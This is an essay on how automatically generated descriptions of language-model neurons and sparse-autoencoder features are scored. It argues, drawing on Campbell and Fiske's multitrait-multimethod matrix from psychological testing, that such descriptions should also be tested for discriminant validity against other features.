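# Discriminant validity as a missing test for descriptions of model features

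## How features in a language model are described and scored

A feature description is a short text, often one sentence, that states what makes one internal part of a neural network active. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, now use language models to produce these descriptions in bulk. They grade each description by how well it predicts when its part of the network is active. Psychologists require their tests to have discriminant validity, which means that a measure of one thing should not agree too closely with measures of other things. By the same standard, a feature description should fit its own part of the network better than it fits the other parts. The usual grading doesn't check this because it tests each description only against its own part.

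### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token becomes a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one fixed position in such a list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it more exactly as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and counts it as firing when its activation is positive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader word "unit" for anything in a network that produces a single number for a given input.

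Neurons are hard to describe because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated kinds of text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that this is caused by superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. To recover these directions, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary.

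Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the equations for the SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. An encoder takes the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token and computes a value for each feature $i$,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector,

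$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

with $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction that belongs to feature $i$. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second grows with total feature activity, so training favors using few features at a time. The three dictionaries held roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. In the largest dictionary, that is less than one feature in 100,000. One of these features fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and references to it. Each feature has one activation value per token, so it counts as a unit, as a neuron does.

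Language models have too many features for people to read through examples of each one by hand. Even GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to read the examples and describe the neurons, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features later that year, and almost every method since has been a variation on it.

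### One feature from start to finish

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and illustrated it with a real feature. They first ran the model over ten million tokens of text and recorded each feature's activations. The example feature activated on passages including "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". Rare features are already a problem at this stage. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9b model, 15% never fired on the sample, and about 30% fired no more than 200 times.

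A second language model, the explainer, then looks for what the activating passages have in common. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70b and showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens highlighted and their strengths listed after the passage. For the example feature, it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that these often mark a return, a reversal or a shift. An explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write a concise, specific description that misses the weaker ones. Showing it passages spread evenly over all strengths can make the description too broad to be informative. Explaining a million features this way costs about $200.

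Next, a second language model, the scorer, receives the description and a new set of passages without their activations. Some of these passages activate the feature and some do not, and the scorer uses only the description to predict which ones do. The passages have to be new because a description could otherwise score well by fitting chance patterns in the 40 passages the explainer used to write it. The score comes from comparing the scorer's predictions with the recorded activations.

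### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, the original form of scoring, requires the most from the scorer, which must predict an activation for every token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues report scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. A description about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no description at all.

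Paulo and colleagues argued that this level of detail is unnecessary. An SAE feature is almost always inactive, so most of the variation in its activity is between on and off, and a good description should let a reader tell the two apart. In their detection method, the scorer therefore judges only whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the tester marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

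A description that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts may score high on fuzzing but lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Of the newer scores, fuzzing correlates best with simulation. Paulo and colleagues also tried a method that uses less compute and involves no judging. A small encoder model turns the description and the passages into vectors, and the similarity between the vectors serves as the prediction.

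### The formulas

Write $a_i$ for the unit's real activation on item $i$ (a token or a passage) and $c_i$ for the activation predicted from the description. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}},$$

where the bars stand for averages. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions that bear no linear relation to the activations. Rescaling either set of numbers leaves it unchanged, so it does not matter that the scorer answers on a 0-to-10 scale while the unit has a scale of its own.

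The other common metrics need yes-or-no values. The tester picks a cutoff above which the unit counts as active, and rounds the prediction to yes or no. Each item then falls into one of four groups:

- true positive (TP): the description fits and the unit is active
- false positive (FP): the description fits but the unit is inactive
- false negative (FN): the unit is active but the description does not fit
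- true negative (TN): neither

From the counts come

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

Recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that fit the description. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on non-activating inputs.

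Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on the first three. The description "dog" fits two of the three active pictures and none of the inactive ones, so its recall is 0.67 and its precision is 1. Its F1 score is 0.8 and its balanced accuracy is 0.83.

The scores above treat the description as the predictor and the activation as the target. Some papers do the reverse and score the unit as a detector of the concept. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. The description "dog" would then have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. F1 would stay at 0.8, but balanced accuracy would change to 0.88. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that both conventions are in use and neither is wrong, so a reader has to check the definition before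 comparing two papers. Terms also vary between papers. For instance, Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the requirement that the concept be reliably present whenever the feature is active, which is recall when the description is the predictor.

Another common score is the AUC (area under the curve), which a tester can compute if the scorer gives graded predictions. It is the probability that a randomly drawn activating item gets a higher prediction than a randomly drawn inactive one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

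### Top-and-random sampling

These scores all depend on which texts are in the test. A given feature is usually inactive on a random passage, so a purely random test would need many passages to catch a few activations, and each passage costs money to simulate. The usual solution is top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the test passages from those that activate the feature most strongly and the other half at random from the corpus. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical procedure, in which GPT-4 writes the description from five strongly activating fragments of 64 tokens, and GPT-3.5 then simulates the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

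Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give a second reason from the 2023 work for scoring a neuron on its strongest activations. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers everything it does, and this scoring shows how the method would perform without that problem. They also note that neuron scores are generally quite low on random text but look more encouraging on the mixed sample.

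The mixture differs greatly from ordinary text. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, 25 inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 were chosen at random, so the strongest inputs took up about 250 times their natural share of the test. Few inputs had moderate or weak activations. Paulo and colleagues accept that the sampling introduces bias and describe it as a way to get a steadier score from few examples. One effect of the bias is that broad descriptions score too high.

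### Practice in 2026

The procedure has changed less since 2023 than the models used in it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes a new kind of SAE, still follows the pipeline of Bills and colleagues to show that its features are interpretable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, with Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as explainers. They computed simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, and a fourth score called purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, and the tester checks whether the unit's highest activations fall on the passages rated as expressing it clearly. Their detection test uses the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and ten random passages that don't activate it. In SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs,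 a language model writes a description and then predicts which held-out sequences activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, according to the formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

Many researchers take their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts them for many open dictionaries, instead of running an explainer themselves. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Neuronpedia's descriptions for dictionaries of 262,000 features from the Gemma Scope 2 collection to train a model that describes features without example texts. The method inserts a feature's decoder direction (the $\mathbf{d}_i$ above) into a language model's internal activations and fine-tunes the later layers to produce the description.

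According to a language-model judge, the best version agreed with the Neuronpedia description 52.3% of the time on 1,000 features outside the training set. This test compares the new description only with an older description of the same feature, which an explainer had inferred from strongly activating texts, and does not involve activations. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement does not establish that a description is correct.

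These tests check each description only against its own feature. The description about returns and reversals is scored on a mix of passages that activate its feature and passages that do not. Another feature in the same dictionary might also fire on "retreat" and "circle back", but the tests would not check whether the description fits that feature too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) class successful prediction on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they call for hard negatives, counterexamples and a demonstration that the description distinguishes its feature from similar ones. A dictionary of 131,000 features allows about 17 billion pairings of a description with a feature, and the standard procedure scores only the 131,000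 that pair a description with its own feature.

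## Convergent and discriminant validity in psychological testing

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with tests of personality and intelligence. A test could correlate with everything its author expected and still not measure the trait it was named after. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what further evidence a test needs.

### Construct validity

An employer who uses a block-handling test to hire workers only needs to know how well the scores predict job performance. A test of anxiety is harder to check because nobody can observe anxiety directly, and every stand-in for it, such as sweating or a psychiatrist's rating, is also an imperfect measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume their test performance reflects. Construct validity is the degree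 to which the construct accounts for differences in test scores. Researchers must study it when they accept no outside criterion as fully adequate.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a "test X" that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Test X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. These results support the anxiety interpretation, but it is the negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and values that make it fairly safe to reject the aspiration interpretation, because a test of academic aspiration should have correlated with them.

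Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable behavior, and they call this system of laws a nomological network. The network around anxiety predicts some correlations and rules out others, so an anxiety test can fail by correlating with measures it shouldn't. Even an expected correlation can be too high. Test makers choose intelligence items partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect.

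Correlations of this kind can also put rough limits on a test's validity. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity. This suggests that creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variance, but the lower limit is tentative because the overlap might involve some other skill the problem requires.

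### Campbell and Fiske's argument

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a standard procedure. Psychologists usually rejected a test because it correlated too weakly with other measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test also fails if it correlates too strongly with tests its author meant it to differ from. Anyone who proposes a new trait assumes that it differs from existing ones. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "One cannot define without implying distinctions", and held that researchers should check those distinctions as part of validating a test.

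A test therefore needs discriminant validity as well as convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait.

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines a trait with a way of measuring it. A questionnaire about dominance picks up differences in dominance, but also differences in how people fill in questionnaires, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the item states. Campbell and Fiske call the second kind of variation method variance. If two questionnaires correlate, the traits may be related, or the people who tend to agree may have agreed with both. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs at least two methods. The researcher also needs at least two traits, because two methods may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait being measured.

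### The matrix block by block

The procedure is to measure several traits by several methods each and correlate every score with every other score. The result is the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. Campbell and Fiske illustrated it with invented numbers for three traits and three methods. The part covering the first two methods looks like this, with A1 standing for trait A measured by method 1:

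| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself, for example when the same people take it twice. Campbell and Fiske see reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, using methods that are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

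The bold values form the validity diagonal. Each one correlates the same trait across two methods.

The same-method triangle below each set of reliabilities contains the correlations between different traits measured in the same way. Campbell and Fiske call it the heterotrait-monomethod triangle. For method 1, the correlations are 0.51, 0.38 and 0.37.

The two different-method triangles lie on either side of the validity diagonal. Each entry in them is the correlation between two different traits measured by two different methods. The triangles can differ from each other because correlating trait A by method 1 with trait B by method 2 uses different scores from correlating trait B by method 1 with trait A by method 2.

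In the matrix, A1 correlates 0.57 with A2, which measures the same trait by another method. It correlates 0.51 with B1, which measures a different trait by the same method, and only 0.22 with B2, which shares neither trait nor method. The last two correlations both compare traits A and B, so if the tests are about equally reliable, the increase from 0.22 to 0.51 is due to the shared method.

### The four criteria

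Campbell and Fiske judge a matrix by four criteria, in this order:

1. The values on the validity diagonal should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further study. This is the evidence for convergent validity, and the other three criteria concern discriminant validity.
2. Each value on the validity diagonal should be higher than the values in its row and column of the different-method triangles. Trait A passes easily, with 0.57 against 0.22, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.09.
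3. A measure should correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. A1 passes narrowly, with 0.57 against 0.51. A2 fails, because it correlates 0.68 with B2.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations in all the triangles. In the example, A and B have the strongest correlation in each one, although the general level varies a lot.

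Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, obvious as it may seem, and sometimes did so even with fairly large validity values. They thought failure on the third was probably typical of research on individual differences.

The comparisons still work when the methods are not fully independent. If two methods share some method variance, every correlation between them rises, including those on the validity diagonal. The diagonal values then mean little on their own, but how far they exceed the correlations in the neighboring triangles is still informative. Campbell and Fiske suspected that this relative evidence might be all researchers could hope for in practice.

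Convergent and discriminant validity also differ in how much evidence is enough. Agreement between two clearly distinct methods is a satisfactory minimum for convergence. No set amount of evidence is enough for discrimination, because a study can only show that a trait differs from the other traits in the matrix. In Campbell and Fiske's example, a researcher could probably distinguish social poise from an interest in art easily, but this would not show that the measure can distinguish social poise from leadership, which is the harder and more important comparison.

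### The social intelligence test

The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was the classic case of a test that failed because it correlated too highly with a measure of something else. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike correlated five of its subtests with five subtests of a general ability test, the George Washington Mental Alertness Test. Campbell and Fiske found that six of these subtests fit the design of an MTMM matrix, though Thorndike had not planned the study as one. Each test had one subtest that relied on memory, one on comprehension and one on vocabulary, and Campbell and Fiske treated these as three methods. The three social intelligence subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states.

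The correlations across methods were as follows. The middle column has two values per row because either test can supply either subtest.

| Methods compared | Social with social | Social with alertness | Alertness with alertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and comprehension | 0.30 | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Memory and vocabulary | 0.23 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Comprehension and vocabulary | 0.31 | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.48 |

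If social intelligence were a separate trait, the first column should be higher than the second. It is lower in every comparison but one (0.30 against 0.29). Some of the gaps are tiny and could easily be due to chance, so the overall pattern matters more than any single comparison. On average, two social subtests correlate 0.28, a social subtest and an alertness subtest of a different kind correlate 0.33, and two alertness subtests correlate 0.48. A person's score on one social subtest was therefore slightly less useful for predicting their score on another than their score on a test of general ability was. Thorndike's factor analysis of all ten subtests led to the same general conclusion.

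By themselves, the three positive correlations in the first column, from 0.23 to 0.31 between such different subtests, could pass for modest evidence that social intelligence exists. Only comparison with the second column undermines that interpretation. Campbell and Fiske argue more generally that single values from a validity diagonal cannot be interpreted without the rest of the matrix. Yet they found full matrices rare in the testing literature, where most studies reported either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one.

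What counts as a trait also depends on the question. After the test failed as a measure of social intelligence, Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same correlations to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, with social and abstract content as the two methods. Comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) then showed some validity of their own, but memory (0.31) did not.

### Method variance

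Method variance is easiest to see in ratings. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated 0.63, which was too high to believe. The likely cause was a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific judgment.

Kelley and Krey provided a fuller example in 1934, measuring schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive with peer ratings and a word-association test. In the peer ratings, different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, not far below the reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Children rated high on honesty tended to be rated high on the other traits too. Across the two methods, the same trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16. School drive was the only trait for which this correlation exceeded all the cross-method correlations with other traits, and the margin was 0.01. Campbell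 and Fiske describe the result as "almost total invalidity".

A shared method can also lend support to a false theory. Burwen and Campbell measured attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers by interview and by a trait checklist. In the interviews, attitudes toward father and boss correlated 0.64, which fits the idea that people have one general attitude toward authority. When one of these attitudes was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. A researcher who had run only the interviews might have taken the 0.64 as confirmation of a general attitude toward authority.

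Campbell and Fiske then looked for a more favorable case and analyzed ratings of 124 first-year clinical psychology students on 22 traits. The students rated themselves and three teammates with whom they had lived for six days, and staff members rated them as well. Campbell and Fiske considered the validity of these ratings about the best that personality ratings could offer, and 13 of the 22 traits showed highly significant validity in all three pairings of methods. Even so, the ratings did not always distinguish similar traits. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.43 for talkativeness, both among the highest validities in the study. But self-ratings of assertiveness correlated even more strongly, at 0.48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

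### Correcting for unreliability

The word-association test's low correlations with other methods might reflect noise rather than a lack of validity. Its reliabilities were only 0.28 to 0.42, and low reliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else.

The standard answer is to estimate what the correlation would be without random error. Treat each score as a true part plus an error, $x = t_x + e_x$ and $y = t_y + e_y$, where the errors are unrelated to the true parts and to each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of $x$ and $y$, but they do add to the variance of each. The reliability $r_{xx}$ is the share of the variance of $x$ that comes from $t_x$, and likewise for $r_{yy}$. It follows that the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_{xx}r_{yy}}$, so

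$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}.$$

For honesty in the Kelley and Krey data, the correlation across methods was 0.12 and the reliabilities were 0.80 and 0.38. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to $0.12/\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.38} \approx 0.22$. The same correction raises the correlation between honesty and school drive, both from peer ratings, from 0.78 to about 0.92. Noise therefore explains only a little of the failure. After the correction, peer ratings barely distinguish honesty from school drive, and their honesty scores still correlate only weakly with the other test of honesty.

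The correction can also make a large difference in the opposite direction, by showing that two measures capture the same trait. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, simulated pairs of three-item scales whose underlying traits correlated perfectly. The raw scores correlated about 0.84 with good items but only about 0.41 with weak ones. A researcher who looked only at raw correlations could conclude that the weak scales measure clearly different things. The corrected correlations averaged close to 1 in both cases.

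The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. A halo effect breaks this assumption because it pushes both ratings in the same direction, so the corrected 0.92 above still contains method variance. The formula can also give estimates above 1, which are impossible for a correlation. Rönkkö and Cho note that factor analysis can produce impossible values too, but they generally prefer it because it can handle more complicated patterns of error.

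### Why cut-offs are conventions

Some guides stop treating two measures as distinct when their corrected correlation reaches 0.70, and others when it reaches 0.85. Rönkkö and Cho regard these figures as rules of thumb. They define discriminant validity as a corrected correlation low enough for researchers to regard the two measures as measuring distinct constructs, and they deliberately don't specify how low that is.

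A correlation cut-off of 0.70 for deciding whether two measures capture the same thing can be wrong in both directions. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, yet they are different things with different causes and consequences. Two thermometers in the same place both measure temperature, but if one works only above freezing and the other only below, their readings correlate only about 0.45, because whichever is out of range shows zero. How high a correlation should be depends on what the theory predicts, how the instruments work and which cases are in the sample.

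Researchers still tend to apply the cut-offs mechanically. Rönkkö and Cho reviewed articles published between 2013 and 2016 in three journals of management and applied psychology. All the studies used the statistics to give a yes-or-no answer rather than treating discriminant validity as a matter of degree.

### Later criticism and a 2026 revision

The four criteria are also rules of thumb. In *Methodology Review* (1986), Schmitt and Stults summarized the early objections to them. Campbell and Fiske gave no way to quantify how far a matrix meets the criteria. They used raw correlations, which mix method variance with random error, so an unreliable test can make another test's method variance look larger than it is. The criteria also rest on the unstated assumptions that methods are unrelated to one another and to the traits, and that each method affects all traits equally.

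One response was to average the correlations of each type and subtract one average from another. Schmitt and Stults illustrate this with a 1980 study by King, Hunter and Schmidt, in which five raters judged workers on four aspects of performance. Correlations averaged 0.29 when both the rater and the aspect differed, 0.52 for the same rater and 0.42 for the same aspect. The method therefore assigns 29% of the variance to a general factor, 23% to the rater (0.52 − 0.29) and 13% to the aspect (0.42 − 0.29). It is simple and quantifies each effect, but only for the matrix as a whole, so researchers can't use it to identify which test is bad.

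Confirmatory factor analysis can, in principle, separate the effects of traits from the effects of methods. It models each score as the sum of a trait factor, a method factor and an error, all estimated together. The version closest to Campbell and Fiske's thinking lets traits correlate with each other and methods correlate with each other, but its estimation often fails to converge or yields impossible results such as negative variances. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that this happens even with data simulated to fit the model. Simpler versions have fewer estimation problems because they restrict the form that method effects can take, but experts don't agree on which version to use. Some psychologists have still suggested replacing Campbell and Fiske's original criteria with these models.

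Marsh and colleagues think this is premature. They keep the criteria but apply them to correlations between underlying (latent) variables, with measurement error removed. To estimate these correlations, they fit a model in which several questionnaire items measure each combination of trait and method. They then test each criterion on the latent correlations, using standard errors. The model usually converges without trouble because it has no separate trait and method factors.

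Marsh and colleagues tried this on 18,047 eighth-graders from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits were self-concept, intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement, and five school subjects served as the methods. The same trait correlated 0.43 on average across subjects, compared with 0.15 for different traits in different subjects, so the second criterion held by a wide margin. The third held by only 0.04, and for mathematics the margin was zero. For the fourth, they listed the correlations among the traits for each subject and correlated the lists, which gave values above 0.8 for every pair of subjects.

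This is better evidence for the statistics than for the independence of the methods. The students answered similarly worded questions about each subject, so the methods differed much less than a questionnaire and observed behavior do. Achievement and aspirations had only one indicator per subject, so the model could not fully correct them for measurement error.

Marsh and colleagues also recommend reading the matrix a second way, with the subjects as the things to distinguish. Achievement scores in different subjects correlated at 0.68 to 0.82, the highest of any trait, which is excellent convergence if achievement is a single general trait. As a measure of what a student has learned in biology in particular, though, the scores fail on discriminant validity, because biology scores correlated 0.82 with earth science scores.

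## What discriminant validity means for a feature description

Features and their descriptions fit the design of Campbell and Fiske's matrix once texts stand in for people.

### The matrix for units and descriptions

Psychologists measure traits and correlate the test scores across people. In a study of features, units take the place of traits, and texts (or tokens) take the place of people. A researcher can measure a unit by running the model and recording the unit's activation, or by giving the unit's description to the scorer and collecting the activations it predicts.

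| Campbell and Fiske's matrix | Matrix for units |
|---|---|
| Persons | Texts or tokens |
| Traits | Units |
| Methods | Recorded activation; activation predicted from the description |
| Validity diagonal | Description of unit *i* with activation of unit *i* |
| Different-method triangles | Description of unit *i* with activation of unit *j* |
| Same-method triangles | Activations of units *i* and *j*; predictions from descriptions *i* and *j* |
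| Reliabilities | The same measurement, repeated on the same texts |

The simulation score compares a unit only with its own description, so it is a single entry on the validity diagonal. Campbell and Fiske thought such a value could not be interpreted on its own. Entries off the diagonal correlate the activations predicted from one unit's description with another unit's actual activations. All the entries together form a cross-prediction table, which shows how well each description predicts each unit.

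As an invented example, take 100 passages, of which four are about trains, four about ferries, four about court cases and 88 about other things. Three units each fire on one of the three topics and on nothing else. The explainer describes them as "transport", "ferries" and "court cases", and the scorer applies these descriptions without error. The correlations are then:

| Description | Train unit | Ferry unit | Court unit |
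|---|---|---|---|
| "transport" (for the train unit) | **0.69** | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| "ferries" (for the ferry unit) | −0.04 | **1.00** | −0.04 |
| "court cases" (for the court unit) | −0.04 | −0.04 | **1.00** |

A standard pipeline would report only the bold values. The description "transport" gets a respectable 0.69 on the train unit, but it predicts the ferry unit equally well. It therefore fails Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, that a diagonal value should exceed the others in its row and column. The ferry unit's description avoids this problem because it predicts the ferry unit better than "transport" does.

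The same-method correlations help to show whether predictions overlap because of the descriptions or because the units themselves are similar. The activations of the train and ferry units correlate at −0.04, while the predictions from their descriptions correlate at 0.69, so the descriptions make the units seem more similar than they are. If the activations had also correlated at 0.69, even perfect descriptions would have produced predictions that overlapped this much.

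### Why each unit's own test texts are not enough

The table requires every unit's activations on the same texts, because a correlation needs a pair of values for each text. Current pipelines pick the texts separately for each unit. In one set of experiments, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of SAE-like dictionaries that can span several layers, used ten of a feature's top activating tokens and 15 random tokens. The ferry unit would probably be inactive on nearly all the texts chosen to test the court unit. If it were inactive on all of them, its correlation with any description would be undefined, because its activation would not vary.

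Comparing scores from separate tests doesn't solve the problem. A description might score 0.7 on one unit's texts and 0.6 on another's only because the first set had easier negatives.

The missing recordings take little compute. One pass of a text through the model and the SAE gives the activations of all the features, and Paulo and colleagues already record these before choosing any passages. Scoring takes more compute, but the scorer needs to apply each description to each text only once, and researchers can then correlate its predictions with the activations of any number of units. For 50 descriptions and 1,000 texts, 50,000 predictions are enough to fill all 2,500 entries in the table.

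Sparsity makes a common set of texts awkward to use. According to Paulo and colleagues, activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. A random sample of 1,000 texts would usually contain none, so the common set must include texts that activate each unit being compared.

A table can also be called an MTMM matrix without testing discrimination. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features by standards from five fields, includes an "MTMM matrix" for a single feature. Its rows and columns are SAEs trained from two random seeds, a probe (a classifier trained to detect a concept in the activations) and an analysis of the model's weights. Only the cell comparing the two SAEs is filled in, with "low-moderate" agreement. Filling in the other cells would test whether the methods converge, but not whether they distinguish the feature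 from another trait, because the table includes only one trait.

### Two claims behind a label

A researcher who labels a feature "deception" might be making either of two claims. The first is that the label fits this feature better than it fits other features, which can be tested by comparing how well the same label fits each one. The second is that the feature responds to deception and not to related things such as sarcasm, fiction or hypothetical scenarios. Testing this requires comparing the same feature's responses to different kinds of text. Mechanistic Validity lists these contrasts for a deception feature and notes that researchers rarely test them. In matrix terms, the traits are now human concepts, and the methods might be the feature's activation and people's judgments of the texts.

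Templeton and colleagues did run tests of this kind on a few features of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python code and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. A detector of typing errors would also fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English, but this feature did not. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, which involve no misspelling. Another feature fired on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not on the same name when the function multiplies them. These are good tests because the rival interpretations predicted different results.

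These tests show what the feature responds to, not whether the description fits it better than it fits other features. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the dictionary contains many features for different kinds of code errors, so "errors in code" may describe the feature they studied accurately and fit several others about as well. Conversely, a dictionary might have only one feature that responds to deception at all. The description "deception" would then fit that feature better than any other, even if the feature fired just as strongly on sarcasm.

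The Golden Gate Bridge feature in "Scaling Monosemanticity" has some evidence of both kinds. The paper compared the average activations of all features on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average for every version. This compares features on shared texts, although the texts are all versions of one sentence. The feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so it clearly distinguishes the bridge from related concepts only when it fires strongly.

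### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on the usual score can be put as a short argument:

1. Someone who gives a unit a label implies that the label distinguishes this unit from others.
2. Evidence supports a distinction only if it could have come out differently had there been no distinction.
3. The usual score depends on the activations of one unit.
4. Therefore, the usual score does not support the distinction.

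Some uses of a label don't require it to single out one feature. A person browsing a dictionary may want only a rough topic, and "something to do with law" is helpful even if 200 other features deserve the same label. The usual score is enough for purposes like this. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) points out that a description can be true of a feature without identifying it. "The model uses *a* plural-noun feature here" can be true when many such features exist, but "the plural-noun feature" doesn't identify which one is meant. Even a rough label implies some distinction, because "something to do with law" would mislead the person browsing if the feature fired equally on legal and non-legal text. A rough label therefore has to pass fewer comparisons than one meant to identify a feature, but it still has to pass some.

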